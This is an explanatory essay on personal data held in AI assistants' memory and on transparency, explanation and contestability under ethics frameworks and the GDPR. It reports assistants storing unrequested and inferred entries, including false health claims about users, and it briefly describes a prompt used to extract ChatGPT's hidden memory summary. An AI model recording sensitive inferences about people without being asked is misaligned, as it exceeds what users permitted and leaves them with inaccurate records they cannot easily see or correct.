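# Transparency, explanation and contestability for personal data stored in AI systems

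## How AI systems come to hold data about people

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot keep past conversations with their users, short notes on users' preferences and circumstances, and longer summaries that software compiles from months of chats. Memory here means information about a person that an AI system keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. It saves people from repeating themselves, but it also leaves a company with an account of their work, health, family and tastes, most of which they never asked it to record. Transparency lets people see what the company holds about them. Explanation lets them understand where that information came from and what effect it has. Contestability lets them dispute it and get a reasoned response, which may include changing it.

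### The storage cycle

A language model, the program that generates an assistant's replies, does not itself store information about users between conversations. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, points out that developers have to add memory as a separate component. The model receives a block of text as its input and continues it. Any information about a user that the model draws on must be in that block, unless it absorbed the information in training. Memory is therefore a cycle in which the model picks out a detail from what a person writes, and software stores the detail and copies it into the input of a later conversation.

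In a hypothetical example, a user named Ana opens a chat by saying that her father has Parkinson's disease and asking what to expect. Ten messages later, she asks which exercises help with a morning tremor. The model then stores what looks like a lasting fact about her: "Ana has Parkinson's disease".

Ana did not ask it to store anything, which is typical. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested copies of their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and then donated them. ChatGPT saves a memory by sending a sentence to an internal tool called "bio". The researchers traced each of these calls to the user message that triggered it, collecting 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember"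 or "note that"; ChatGPT initiated the other 96% itself. The researchers searched for a list of trigger words, so they will have missed some requests that users phrased differently, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

Some entries repeat what a person stated, and others are inferences the system made about the person. Dash and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, rate how well each entry followed from the user's own history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user's request for "bands like Nirvana" became the entry "User likes Nirvana". Some of the low ratings are unfair because the user had uploaded a file that the rating model could not see. Still, people with any entries had about 32 each on average, so a 9% share of weak or unsupported entries would be nearly three per person.

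Like the Nirvana example, Ana's entry turns a question about a subject into a claim about the person who asked. "Ana has Parkinson's disease" reads the same whether she said it or the model guessed it. A reader could tell which only from the entry's provenance, a record of where it came from, when, and whether it was a statement or an inference.

The system can then store the detail as a saved entry, which is a short, separate note like "is vegetarian". It can also add the detail to a derived profile, a summary of the person that it writes and updates from many conversations. Products mix the two. Microsoft says on its help page that Copilot merges related saved memories and updates outdated ones. Claude keeps a set of short files by topic and, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, adds to them while the user is still chatting. Ana's sentence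 might stay as a line in a list, or it might become half a sentence about managing Parkinson's and staying active, which may be hard to trace to a particular chat. Deleting a conversation does not automatically delete a memory the assistant made from it, according to both OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

*I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes how ChatGPT carried personal data from earlier chats into a new one. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to put a dog in a pelican costume, and the resulting picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay, the town where Willison lives. When Willison asked why, ChatGPT answered that the town had come up in earlier chats. Willison then used a prompt that makes the model print the summary of past conversations that ChatGPT places in its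 input at the start of each new chat. The summary covered software projects, cooking, a fondness for pelicans, the average length of Willison's messages and a count of recent messages with "good interaction quality". The model transcribed the summary itself, so some details may be wrong, but the sign in the picture is consistent with it.

For Ana, the effect might come three months later, when she asks for ideas for a walking holiday and gets short, flat routes close to a hospital. She does not see the sentence that produced them. If she answers that flat is fine, the model may use her reply to write another entry, perhaps that she has limited mobility. Dash and colleagues found some sign of this feedback in real data. The wording of entries matched the user's history much better when the researchers counted earlier memories as part of that history, which suggests that old entries help to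 shape new ones.

### From a list of notes to a running summary

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small group of users in February 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024) and extended it to free accounts that September. The first version kept a list of saved entries. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (July 2025), an OpenAI manager compared it to a notebook. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes two weaknesses of this version: ChatGPT did not remember anything outside the saved entries, and those entries became outdated. The Axios reporter encountered the second problem when a portrait requested from ChatGPT, based on its memories, included a wedding ring even though the reporter's marriage had ended.

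In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. A background process that the company calls "dreaming" reads many chats and compiles what seems useful. At first only paying users had this, and free users got a lighter version that June. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a stronger version released in June 2026. This version revises memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and it has a summary page that users can read and correct.

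This deals with staleness, but it also changes what a person can keep track of. A saved entry that Ana checked in March would normally be unchanged in May, whereas a derived profile may have changed without her doing anything. Willison, a heavy user who had been content to browse the old notes and delete the unhelpful ones, objected to the 2025 version for this reason.

Other companies followed within months. Microsoft scheduled memory in its workplace Copilot for July 2025, on by default. In August 2025, Gemini began to learn from past chats, a setting that Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* describes as "on by default". In January 2026, Google let users choose whether to connect Gemini to their Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). Anthropic opened Claude's memory to free users in March 2026, according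 to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). In August, it combined that memory with the memory in Cowork, its product for giving Claude longer tasks, and left it on by default for free and individual paid accounts.

By the autumn of 2026, AI assistants with long-term memory usually had it on by default. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) lists seven such assistants (ChatGPT, Replika, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Mistral and Grok), and all but Mistral use memory unless the user opts out. Meta AI and Perplexity also had memory in early 2026 but dropped it during the study.

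### Where the data sits

A person's data rarely sits in one place. If Ana has used an assistant for a year, connected her email and left the settings alone, the company may hold something about her in each of these:

| Place | What it might hold about Ana | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved entries | "Ana has Parkinson's disease", as a separate note | Ana, in her settings, and the company |
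| Derived profile | A remark on her health inside a longer summary | The company in full, Ana often only in outline |
| Past chats that the assistant searches on demand | The conversation about her father | Ana, the company and, in some services, human reviewers |
| Connected files and email | A letter from her father's neurologist | Ana, the company that hosts the file, and the assistant's provider for whatever the assistant retrieves |
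| Activity logs | Times of use, device, rough location, traces of deleted entries | Company staff, with Ana seeing part at most |
| Model weights | Traces of her chats, if the company trained a model on them | Nobody, as readable records |

Model weights are the numbers inside a trained model. They can encode facts about people without storing those facts as records, so removing one person's data from the weights ("unlearning") is a separate technical problem from deleting a record.

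The third column needs some care. An OpenAI team lead told Axios in 2025 that "Your memories are only visible to you", which may well be true as far as other users are concerned. But according to OpenAI's help page, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user has switched that off, and it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* is more explicit about human readers. It says that reviewers, some at outside firms, read a subset of chats. Google detaches chats from the user's account before passing them to those firms, and it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals.

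Employers may also be able to read what an AI system remembers about their employees. Microsoft tells business customers that they can search Copilot's memory data with eDiscovery, a tool for finding company records in legal disputes and investigations. Anthropic says that the owner of a company account cannot view an employee's individual memories, but that conversation exports include memory entries.

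Jarin and colleagues divide an assistant's dedicated memory store into visible memory, which the user can inspect, and internal memory, which may stay hidden. The transparency gap is the difference between what a system holds about a person and what that person can see. OpenAI acknowledges such a gap in general terms, saying on its help page that the memory summary is a high-level view and may leave out details.

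### Whose data it is

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. "Ana has Parkinson's disease" qualifies even though it is false, because it still relates to her. It is also special-category data, a narrower class that EU law protects more strictly and that includes data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it carries the legal duties. For a consumer assistant, the controller is normally the company that runs it.

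Dash and colleagues again used GPT-4o, this time to label their 2,050 entries according to these two definitions. It labelled 28% of them as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data. Among participants, 54% had at least one special-category entry and 35% had at least one entry about their health. These figures are rough, since the model agreed with human annotators only about 74% of the time on a test sample. The 28% is probably too low as a legal count, because an entry like "User likes Nirvana" is stored in an identifiable person's account and relates to that person, so it should also count under the GDPR's wording.

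The 7% is more troubling, because OpenAI had said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. That share amounts to more than 130 entries, but the researchers detected only 84 explicit requests of any kind. Even if all of those requests had concerned sensitive topics, around fifty special-category entries would have been unrequested. Anthropic has since adopted a stricter policy for Claude, which by default does not store information about topics such as health, religious beliefs or politics.

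AI memory also routinely stores information about people other than the user. If the assistant had correctly stored "Ana's father has Parkinson's disease", the entry would be health data about a man who may never have used the assistant. OpenAI's launch post gave the example of a user's toddler who loves jellyfish. Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers, including how a user's manager likes to receive updates. Google says it processes data about others when, for example, a user asks for a summary of an email from a named contact.

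Suppose Ana opens her settings and finds the false sentence. It is now visible to her, but she may still have no idea that it came from a question about exercises, or that it explains the flat walking routes. The entry would also be interpretable if the page showed the source chat, the date, a label marking it as the model's inference, and some indication of which answers it had influenced. It would be contestable only if she could say that it is wrong and the company had to consider her objection, answer it with reasons, and change the record if she was right. A delete button gives her some of this by removing the line, but she still wouldn't know whether the same claim survives in a derived profile or will come back the next time she asks about tremors. Her father might also object to the corrected entry, but he has no settings page where he could find it.

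## What the explicability principle asks of stored personal data

Explicability is the ethical principle that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and know who is accountable for it. The texts that established it deal mainly with decisions, such as whether someone gets a loan or parole. Ana's false entry is only a record, and it may never affect an important decision. Older ideas from the early years of computerised files deal with records directly and include much of what Ana would want.

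### Rules for computer records in 1973

In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) convened a committee to study the effects of organisations keeping computer records about people. Its members included Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had written ELIZA, one of the first chatbots. The committee said that most members probably saw no urgent problem at first. They changed their minds as they heard more than 100 witnesses.

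In July 1973, the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's report *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* proposed a federal code with five principles. The first ruled out record systems "whose very existence is secret". The next three let people find out what a record about them contained and how the organisation used it, prevent its use for a new purpose without their consent, and correct it. The fifth required the organisation to make sure that the data were reliable enough for their intended use.

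The detailed requirements are more demanding than most later AI principles. An organisation would have to show people their data in full and "in a form comprehensible to him". People could contest whether the data were accurate, complete, pertinent and necessary to keep. If the organisation refused a correction, it would have to note the person's claim and include it whenever it passed on the disputed data. It would also have to log every access and use, and name one person responsible for the system.

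Those four grounds suit AI memory well. Ana can say that "Ana has Parkinson's disease" is inaccurate. If the company corrects it to "Ana's father has Parkinson's disease", she can still argue that the entry is irrelevant to most of what she uses the assistant for, or that the company has no reason to keep it for years. The log would also help, though in an assistant it would need to record each time the software copied the entry into the model's input. Ana could then see that the entry was in the input when she asked about walking holidays.

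The committee's duty to keep data accurate applied only to data that might be used to judge someone's character, rights, opportunities or benefits. The rights to see and contest a record had no such condition, so a person could use them whether or not anyone had made a decision.

Under the 1973 code, organisations would publish the categories of sources that a system drew on, but they would not have to give the source of each item. Categories are not enough when the system writes its own statements about people, though they may have seemed enough when most of the data came from forms and other organisations' files.

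### Explicability in AI ethics

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, in *AI4People*. They found that four principles from medical ethics covered most of them: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). The other four depend on it, because nobody can judge whether a system is harmful or unfair without some idea of what it does.

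This definition does not include a right to challenge anything. The paper addresses challenges later, among its 20 recommendations. One would let individuals get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" from systems that make "socially significant decisions". Another calls for a redress process, perhaps with an AI ombudsperson or a guided complaints procedure. Floridi and colleagues treat privacy, which they link to people's access to their data and control over its use, as part of avoiding harm. A company could therefore publish a good account of how its memory feature works, name the team responsible, and claim to have met the explicability principle without ever showing Ana her entry, though it would still have to answer for the lapse in privacy.

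In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission made explicability one of the four principles in its ethics guidelines for AI. The group pointed out that people cannot properly contest a decision without information about it, but it put the ability to contest and seek redress under fairness. According to *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), a catalogue of questions for assessing AI risks, most frameworks likewise do not list contestability as a principle, and others cover it only implicitly under transparency or fairness. As a result, designers get little guidance on contestability.

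The expert group also made an allowance for "black box" models, whose particular outputs nobody can fully explain. Developers of such models may need to provide other safeguards, such as traceability, audits and clear communication about what the system can do. How much they must provide depends on the context and on how serious an error's consequences would be.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a non-binding agreement among governments, which revised it in May 2024. The original called for information on the factors and logic behind an output. The revised version adds "the sources of data/input", though only "where feasible and useful". This is an improvement for Ana, whose entry doesn't give its source. The next clause calls for information that lets people adversely affected by a system "challenge its output", but it doesn't call for anyone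 to receive the challenge or reply to it. A separate principle on accountability does call for traceability so that organisations can respond to inquiries.

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, adopted by its member states, goes further on how people can challenge decisions. It says people should have access to the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and should be able to make submissions to "a designated staff member" who can "review and correct the decision". A later chapter on data policy says people should be able to "access and erase their personal data in AI systems". The chapter does not explicitly mention correcting personal data, although its general reference to data subjects' rights may cover it.

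### When there is no decision to explain

Suggesting a short, flat walking route to Ana is hardly a socially significant decision and does not affect her rights, so on a narrow reading neither *AI4People* nor the UNESCO text would entitle her to an explanation. But the same entry may influence hundreds of small answers about travel, exercise, work and money. No single answer would be important enough to create a duty to explain, and Ana would have no obvious moment at which to complain.

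One way around this is to follow the UNESCO text, which calls for a meaningful explanation when an application's effect on someone is not "temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk". One walking route is low risk, but an entry that stays in the system for years and shapes answers without Ana noticing is harder to describe as temporary.

The OECD definition of an AI system offers another reading. It covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, and it lists "content" among those outputs. "Ana has Parkinson's disease" is content that the model generated from a question about exercises. If the entry is an output, Ana can challenge it directly, without waiting for it to cause a bad answer. This seems the more natural reading for inferences and derived profiles. It works less well for a stored chat or a letter from the neurologist, which the system keeps but did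 not write. The 1973 rules still fit those better.

Ana also needs a different explanation, much of which is easier to provide. It is still difficult to explain why a large model produced a particular answer. But ordinary software can save an entry's provenance when the entry is written, so the expert group's allowance for black boxes is a weak reason to omit it. The allowance is more reasonable for explaining why the model took a question about tremor as a statement about Ana, and how much the entry changed a later answer.

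Remedies also differ for stored data. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, a reviewer can reopen that decision. Correcting Ana's entry affects only future answers. It doesn't undo the advice she has already received or correct a second entry on "limited mobility" that the system wrote because of the first. The subject of a decision is also usually identifiable and hears about it, but a record can describe someone, such as Ana's father, who doesn't know it exists.

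### What contestability adds to explanation

Ana may get an explanation of exactly how the mistake happened and still not get it corrected. Contestability is meant to give her a way to do that. *From Stem to Stern* (2024) describes how legal scholars propose a right to contest, while design researchers try to build contestability into systems from the start.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons et al., 2021) analysed responses to an Australian government discussion paper on AI ethics. Most respondents treated contesting as an appeal, made after a decision. Responses also included requests for notice of the decision and an explanation that would give grounds for a challenge. With memory there may be no decision to give notice of, so the natural time for notice is when the system writes the entry. Respondents also raised the question of what exactly people can contest. Ana could contest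 the sentence, the inference behind it, its use in an answer about holidays, or the company's choice to keep it.

Marco Almada, in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), started from the right to human intervention in data protection law. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes Almada's minimum standard that "users and third parties" must be able to "effectively seek human intervention" in an automated decision. Almada also thought that intervention should be possible while developers are still building a system. Because the standard includes third parties, it covers Ana's father, whom most of the principles do not explicitly cover.

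Human intervention may still achieve very little, since a member of staff could open Ana's file, look at the entry and close it again. In *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, Sarra (2020) argued that the right to contest goes beyond human intervention or a general objection to the outcome. On this view, it is the highest in a series of legal tools. People can use the lower ones, such as being told about the processing and seeing the data, to find arguments for a dispute.

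A delete button is a useful test of this idea because it lets Ana make a general objection without giving a reason or persuading anyone. For most entries that is better than a hearing, since few people want to argue with a company about whether they like Nirvana. But without a reason, the company cannot tell whether the entry was false, out of date, or true but private, and the system has no particular grounds to avoid drawing the same conclusion again. If Ana instead disputed the entry and explained, "I was asking about my father," the system would have such grounds.

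*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) models such a right on due process, the principle in US law that a government must give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes something important from them. In 1970, for example, the Supreme Court ruled in favour of John Kelly, whose welfare payments New York City had stopped without a full hearing. The paper distinguishes four basic types of contest procedure along two axes, one from precise rules to loose standards and the other from purely procedural rights to substantive ones. For AI memory, a procedural right might oblige a company to answer Ana within a month, while a substantive right might oblige it to remove any health claim that the person concerned denies. The substantive right would settle her case at once, and it seems reasonable because the company has no better evidence about her health than she does.

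Design researchers are more interested in what a company learns from disputes. Alfrink and colleagues define contestable AI as "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its life, with "a procedural relationship" between the people subject to decisions and the people in control. They aim to use conflict to keep improving the system, according to *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023). If hundreds of users reported that the system had turned a question about a relative into a false diagnosis of the user, the developer could change how the model stores health information, which would help even people who never look at their settings. The framework sets out five system features and six development practices, but in 2023 nobody had validated it and it gave practitioners little they could apply directly.

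### Objections to the principle

The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the explicability principle should apply to decisions rather than to the systems that make them, and that whether a decision needs explaining depends on what is at stake. Software that sorts holiday photos, for example, can be completely opaque without wronging anyone. Robbins also argued that people can judge whether an explanation is acceptable only if they already know which considerations ought to count. But if they know that, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

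If Robbins is right that duties attach to decisions, a company may owe Ana nothing for an entry that affects only her walking routes. One reply is that his argument concerns the inner workings of a system, whereas Ana is asking to read a sentence about herself. The reasons for showing it to her are the ones the HEW committee gave, which do not depend on how the software works or what is at stake in any one answer.

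A second reply is that nobody knows, when the model stores a detail, what it will be used for. Next year Ana might ask the assistant to fill in a travel insurance form, and the false diagnosis could raise the price. The company could then explain the entry properly only if it had saved the source when the model wrote it. So even someone who thinks only serious decisions call for an explanation has a reason to want provenance for every entry.

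The catch has less force for memory than for uses such as medical diagnosis. Everyone knows the criteria for judging Ana's entry: whether it is true, whether she said it and whether the assistant needs it. Even with these criteria, machine learning is still needed, because the difficult part is understanding what people mean in ordinary conversation.

Robbins has a point about the amount of explanation. If the assistant explained every flat route it suggested, Ana would soon stop reading the explanations. A company could save provenance for everything, show it when someone asks, and interrupt the user only over sensitive entries or consequential uses. Both the expert group and the UNESCO text make the amount of explanation depend on the stakes.

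Another objection is that transparency shifts the work of protecting personal data onto users. The company designs the system and profits from it, but Ana has to check a page of entries. The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls this approach "privacy self-management" and argued in 2013 that it overburdens people, who deal with far too many organisations to supervise them all. Checking a few dozen saved entries might take a few minutes, but a derived profile changes by itself, so users of several assistants would have to keep checking the profile in each one. Complaining also takes effort. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey in which 245 people had chosen not to appeal, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no answer.

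This objection is largely correct about disclosure on its own. Individual rights are still useful, however, because some errors are visible only to the person concerned. An auditor who read "Ana has Parkinson's disease" would have no reason to doubt it. But an auditor could find a pattern of similar mistakes across thousands of accounts, which Ana could not. Kaminski and Urban therefore present the right to contest as an addition to general regulation of AI systems.

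Much of the 1973 code also applied without anyone having to ask. Organisations had to keep the log, maintain accuracy, remove outdated data and publish a notice about each system every year. The same approach could put the burden of proof on the company, which would have to justify keeping the diagnosis once Ana denied it. People could also share the work of contesting. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes group rights to contest AI systems, which might let a patients' association challenge how an assistant handles questions about illness. Ana would still have some work to do, but only the part that no one else can do for her.

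Transparency can also conflict with someone else's privacy. If Ana's father asked what the assistant holds about him, a full answer would reveal what Ana had told it. Even if the company only confirmed that an entry exists, he would learn that somebody had discussed his health. UNESCO's member states accepted that transparency may have to be balanced against privacy, safety and security, but didn't say how. The company could perhaps let him object to a claim without showing him the conversation, but he would find that hard to do without having read the claim.

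### Six requirements that someone can check

The requirements below turn these texts into yes-or-no questions about Ana's entry. They are ethical tests, and the law may require more or less. The sixth requirement has the least support in the texts. The HEW committee wanted organisations to note a claim they rejected, and the UNESCO text calls for a reviewer with the power to correct a decision, but neither explicitly calls for a reasoned reply. The requirement follows mainly from the idea of contesting itself, because someone who gets no reply cannot know whether anyone considered the objection.

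| Requirement | Where it comes from | Question about Ana's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Existence known | HEW: no secret record systems | Has the company told Ana about every kind of record it keeps on her, including profiles and logs? |
| Content complete | HEW: data "fully available" to the person | Can Ana see the Parkinson's claim everywhere the company stores it, in the words the system uses? |
| Wording understandable | HEW: "a form comprehensible to him"; Floridi and colleagues: intelligibility | Can Ana tell, without expert help, that the entry attributes the disease to her and not to her father? |
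| Source given | OECD, as revised in 2024: "sources of data/input" | Does the entry show the chat and date it came from, and that the model inferred it? |
| Dispute possible | HEW: procedures to contest data; UNESCO: submissions to someone who can make corrections | Can Ana state why the entry is wrong to someone with the power to change it? |
| Outcome reported | HEW: a note of any rejected claim; UNESCO: review and correction; theories of contestability | Does Ana receive a reply that gives reasons and lists what the company changed, and where? |

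## Working out which legal duties apply

Whether a company has broken the law by storing "Ana has Parkinson's disease" depends on facts outside that sentence. A lawyer or auditor would ask who the controller is, whether the entry is personal data, whether it is special-category data, whether it is used in a significant automated decision, and which country's law applies. Asking in this order saves work, because most of the duties don't apply if the entry isn't personal data.

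### Five questions about one entry

The company that runs the assistant is normally the controller for Ana's personal account. If her employer provides the assistant, the employer is usually the controller and the AI company is a processor, which handles personal data on the employer's behalf. Ana would then have to send any request to her employer.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, can bring in more organisations. According to the AEPD, an outside service that receives personal data to help with a task is a processor, but an insurer that receives treatment costs from a health centre's agent is a controller in its own right. The AEPD expects organisations to map where their agents send data and to record each recipient's role. Ana could also use such a map to find out whom to ask.

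Ana herself has no such duties. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so she may tell an assistant about her father's illness. The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the assistant, which has duties to both Ana and her father.

Ana's false entry is personal data. So is most of what a memory store holds if the company can link it to an account, including a minor note such as "prefers metric units". Statistics about thousands of users may not be personal data if nobody can trace them back to a person. Lawyers still dispute whether model weights can be personal data.

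Organisations may not process special-category data, such as this entry about Ana's health, unless an exception applies. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's highest court ruled that this ban applies even if the information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. The company therefore can't defend the entry by pointing out that Ana is healthy.

Explicit consent seems to be the only realistic exception for a general-purpose assistant, and a memory setting that is on by default doesn't count as explicit consent. Correcting the entry to "Ana's father has Parkinson's disease" would make it accurate, but the company would still lack explicit consent because Ana can't give it for her father.

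The question about decisions comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions that software makes on its own and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A flat walking route doesn't qualify, but a refusal of travel insurance might if the insurer's software made it using a form that the assistant had filled in with the false diagnosis. The insurer would then have to explain its decision to Ana, while the assistant's provider would have to give her a copy of the entry.

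The provider itself could come under Article 22 if it supplied insurers with a health score. In another 2023 case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that producing a score is itself a decision if the organisation that receives the score draws strongly on it.

The GDPR applies to companies established in the EU and to companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Ana's nationality does not affect which law applies. If she lived in London or Los Angeles, British or Californian law would normally apply to her account.

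### What the GDPR requires of a memory store

Article 5 contains the general principles. The company needs a lawful and fair basis for keeping the entry and a specific purpose for it. It may keep only the data needed for that purpose, and only for as long as the purpose requires. It must keep the data secure and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, even if nobody has complained. What is reasonable is open to argument, but software could at least check that a person had made a claim about their own health before saving it as fact. The company is also responsible for proving that it complies.

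Article 12 requires the company to give people information in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, and normally to answer requests within a month and free of charge. A spreadsheet of internal codes would fail the intelligibility requirement even if it contained every entry about Ana.

Articles 13 and 14 require the company to inform people without waiting for a request. Article 13 covers data that the company collects from the person, such as Ana's question about exercises. When it collects the data, the company should tell her who the controller is, why it wants the data, how long it will keep them and what rights she has. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere and adds a duty to state the source, normally within a month. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment on credit scoring, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that data a controller generates itself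 fall under Article 14. The Parkinson's entry therefore seems to fall under Article 14, although it is based on Ana's own question.

A correct entry about her father would also fall under Article 14. The company may have no way to contact him, and the article makes an exception where informing someone is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If that exception applies, the company has to protect his interests in other ways, including by publishing the information. A public privacy notice might satisfy that duty, but it wouldn't tell him that an entry about him exists.

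Article 15 lets Ana find out whether the company holds data about her and get a copy, along with the purposes, the recipients and the planned storage period. If the data did not come from her, the company must also give her "any available information" about their source. This may be the closest thing in the GDPR to a right to provenance, because Ana could use it to ask which chat produced the entry. But the company only has to share information that is available, so if it never recorded the chat, it could answer that it doesn't know. That answer would be hard to reconcile with its duty to prove that its data are accurate, but the GDPR doesn't explicitly require it to save the source of each entry.

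Article 16 lets Ana have the false claim corrected or add missing context. Article 17 lets her have it erased on certain grounds, for example if the company no longer needs it or never had a lawful basis for storing it. The last ground would probably apply if the company stored her health data without her explicit consent. Both rights cover data beyond what the settings page shows, including copies in a derived profile and, in principle, logs, although a company may refuse to erase data it needs for purposes such as a legal claim.

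Article 22 lets a company make significant decisions by software alone only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. The company may use health data in such decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

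Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into their products and, by default, to process only the data needed for each purpose. Default-on memory is hard to reconcile with this requirement. Companies can argue that remembering is the feature's purpose, which seems reasonable for a preferred programming language but weak for a diagnosis. Someone who asks about a tremor wants an answer and hasn't asked for a lasting record, and ChatGPT wrote nearly all the memory entries that Dash and colleagues examined without an explicit request. The AEPD warns specifically against a "default memory" of unnecessary data.

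### A refused phone contract

The Dun & Bradstreet case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman in Austria, whom the Court of Justice calls CK. The operator refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment and found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from saying more. In October 2019 a federal court ruled against it. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand her score. The agency then provided nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

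CK sued again, and the Vienna court noticed that the information the agency had given her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract. The court asked an expert what a proper explanation would contain. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. For CK to check this, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores from the surrounding year that it had calculated by the same rule.

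In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the software used, and the company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. They reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision without understanding why it was made.

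The word "actually" matters because the agency seemed to have described a different calculation from the one the operator relied on. If so, CK could obtain the real credit profile through the ordinary right of access, and the agency would have to explain how it had produced that profile.

The Court of Justice also limited companies' use of trade secrets to withhold explanations. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. The judges found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed in each case. CK might still never see the formula, but the agency can't decide that alone. The judgment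 came more than five years after the 2019 ruling, and the case still had to go back to Vienna.

### How far the ruling reaches an assistant's memory

CK's right to an explanation applies to Article 22 decisions, and an assistant usually makes no such decisions when it uses its memory. For example, the AEPD doesn't count an agent's choice of events for employees, based on interests they have declared, as an Article 22 decision. Suggesting walking routes to Ana is much the same. A decision would count only if it could significantly affect her circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact on her, or, in extreme cases, exclude her or discriminate against her.

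Ana's lawyer could argue that the entry has a prolonged impact, but Article 22 also requires a decision, and a series of suggestions that she is free to ignore is hard to classify as one. The lawyer could also point out that Article 15 requires information about the logic of automated decisions "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers, so the duty might extend to other cases. This wording is weak support for a wider duty, because the Court of Justice derived the right to an explanation mainly from the need to contest an Article 22 decision.

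Other parts of the judgment help Ana even though nobody has made a decision about her. The right of access exists so that people can check that their data are correct and that the company is using the data lawfully. The duty to communicate intelligibly covers everything the company discloses under Article 15. Ana can therefore demand the Parkinson's entry and any derived profile in a form she can understand, but she probably can't demand to know why the assistant chose a flat route on a particular day.

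The approach to trade secrets should apply here too, because the judges based it partly on an earlier case about copies of personal data. If a company withheld Ana's derived profile, claiming that its wording might reveal how the memory software works, it would have to let a regulator or court judge that claim. The same procedure could help with a request from her father, which might otherwise expose her private chats. An authority could read the whole record and decide how much of it he may see.

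### Spain's guidance on agents

The AEPD's February 2026 guidance describes what a memory store would need to meet these duties. It is one national authority's interpretation of existing law, and it addresses organisations that use agents and does not cover domestic use. But the company behind a consumer assistant is also a controller under the GDPR, so much of the guidance is relevant to that company too.

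The guidance distinguishes working memory, which an agent uses to do its tasks, from the logs that an organisation uses to manage the agent. Working memory can be short-term or long-term. Long-term memory includes facts about the user, often in a continuously updated profile, along with past events and rules for carrying out tasks. Ana's entry is one such fact about the user. The logs record what each component did and which services it contacted, so they might hold the only evidence that the software used the entry.

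Logs can protect people by letting an auditor trace who used their data, but they can also become a second, less visible profile. When an organisation uses one language model for several purposes, its log may gather prompts from all of them, including remarks about people unconnected to any of the tasks. The AEPD recommends that a shared component record only the origin and type of each request. The organisation can keep the content in a separate log for each purpose.

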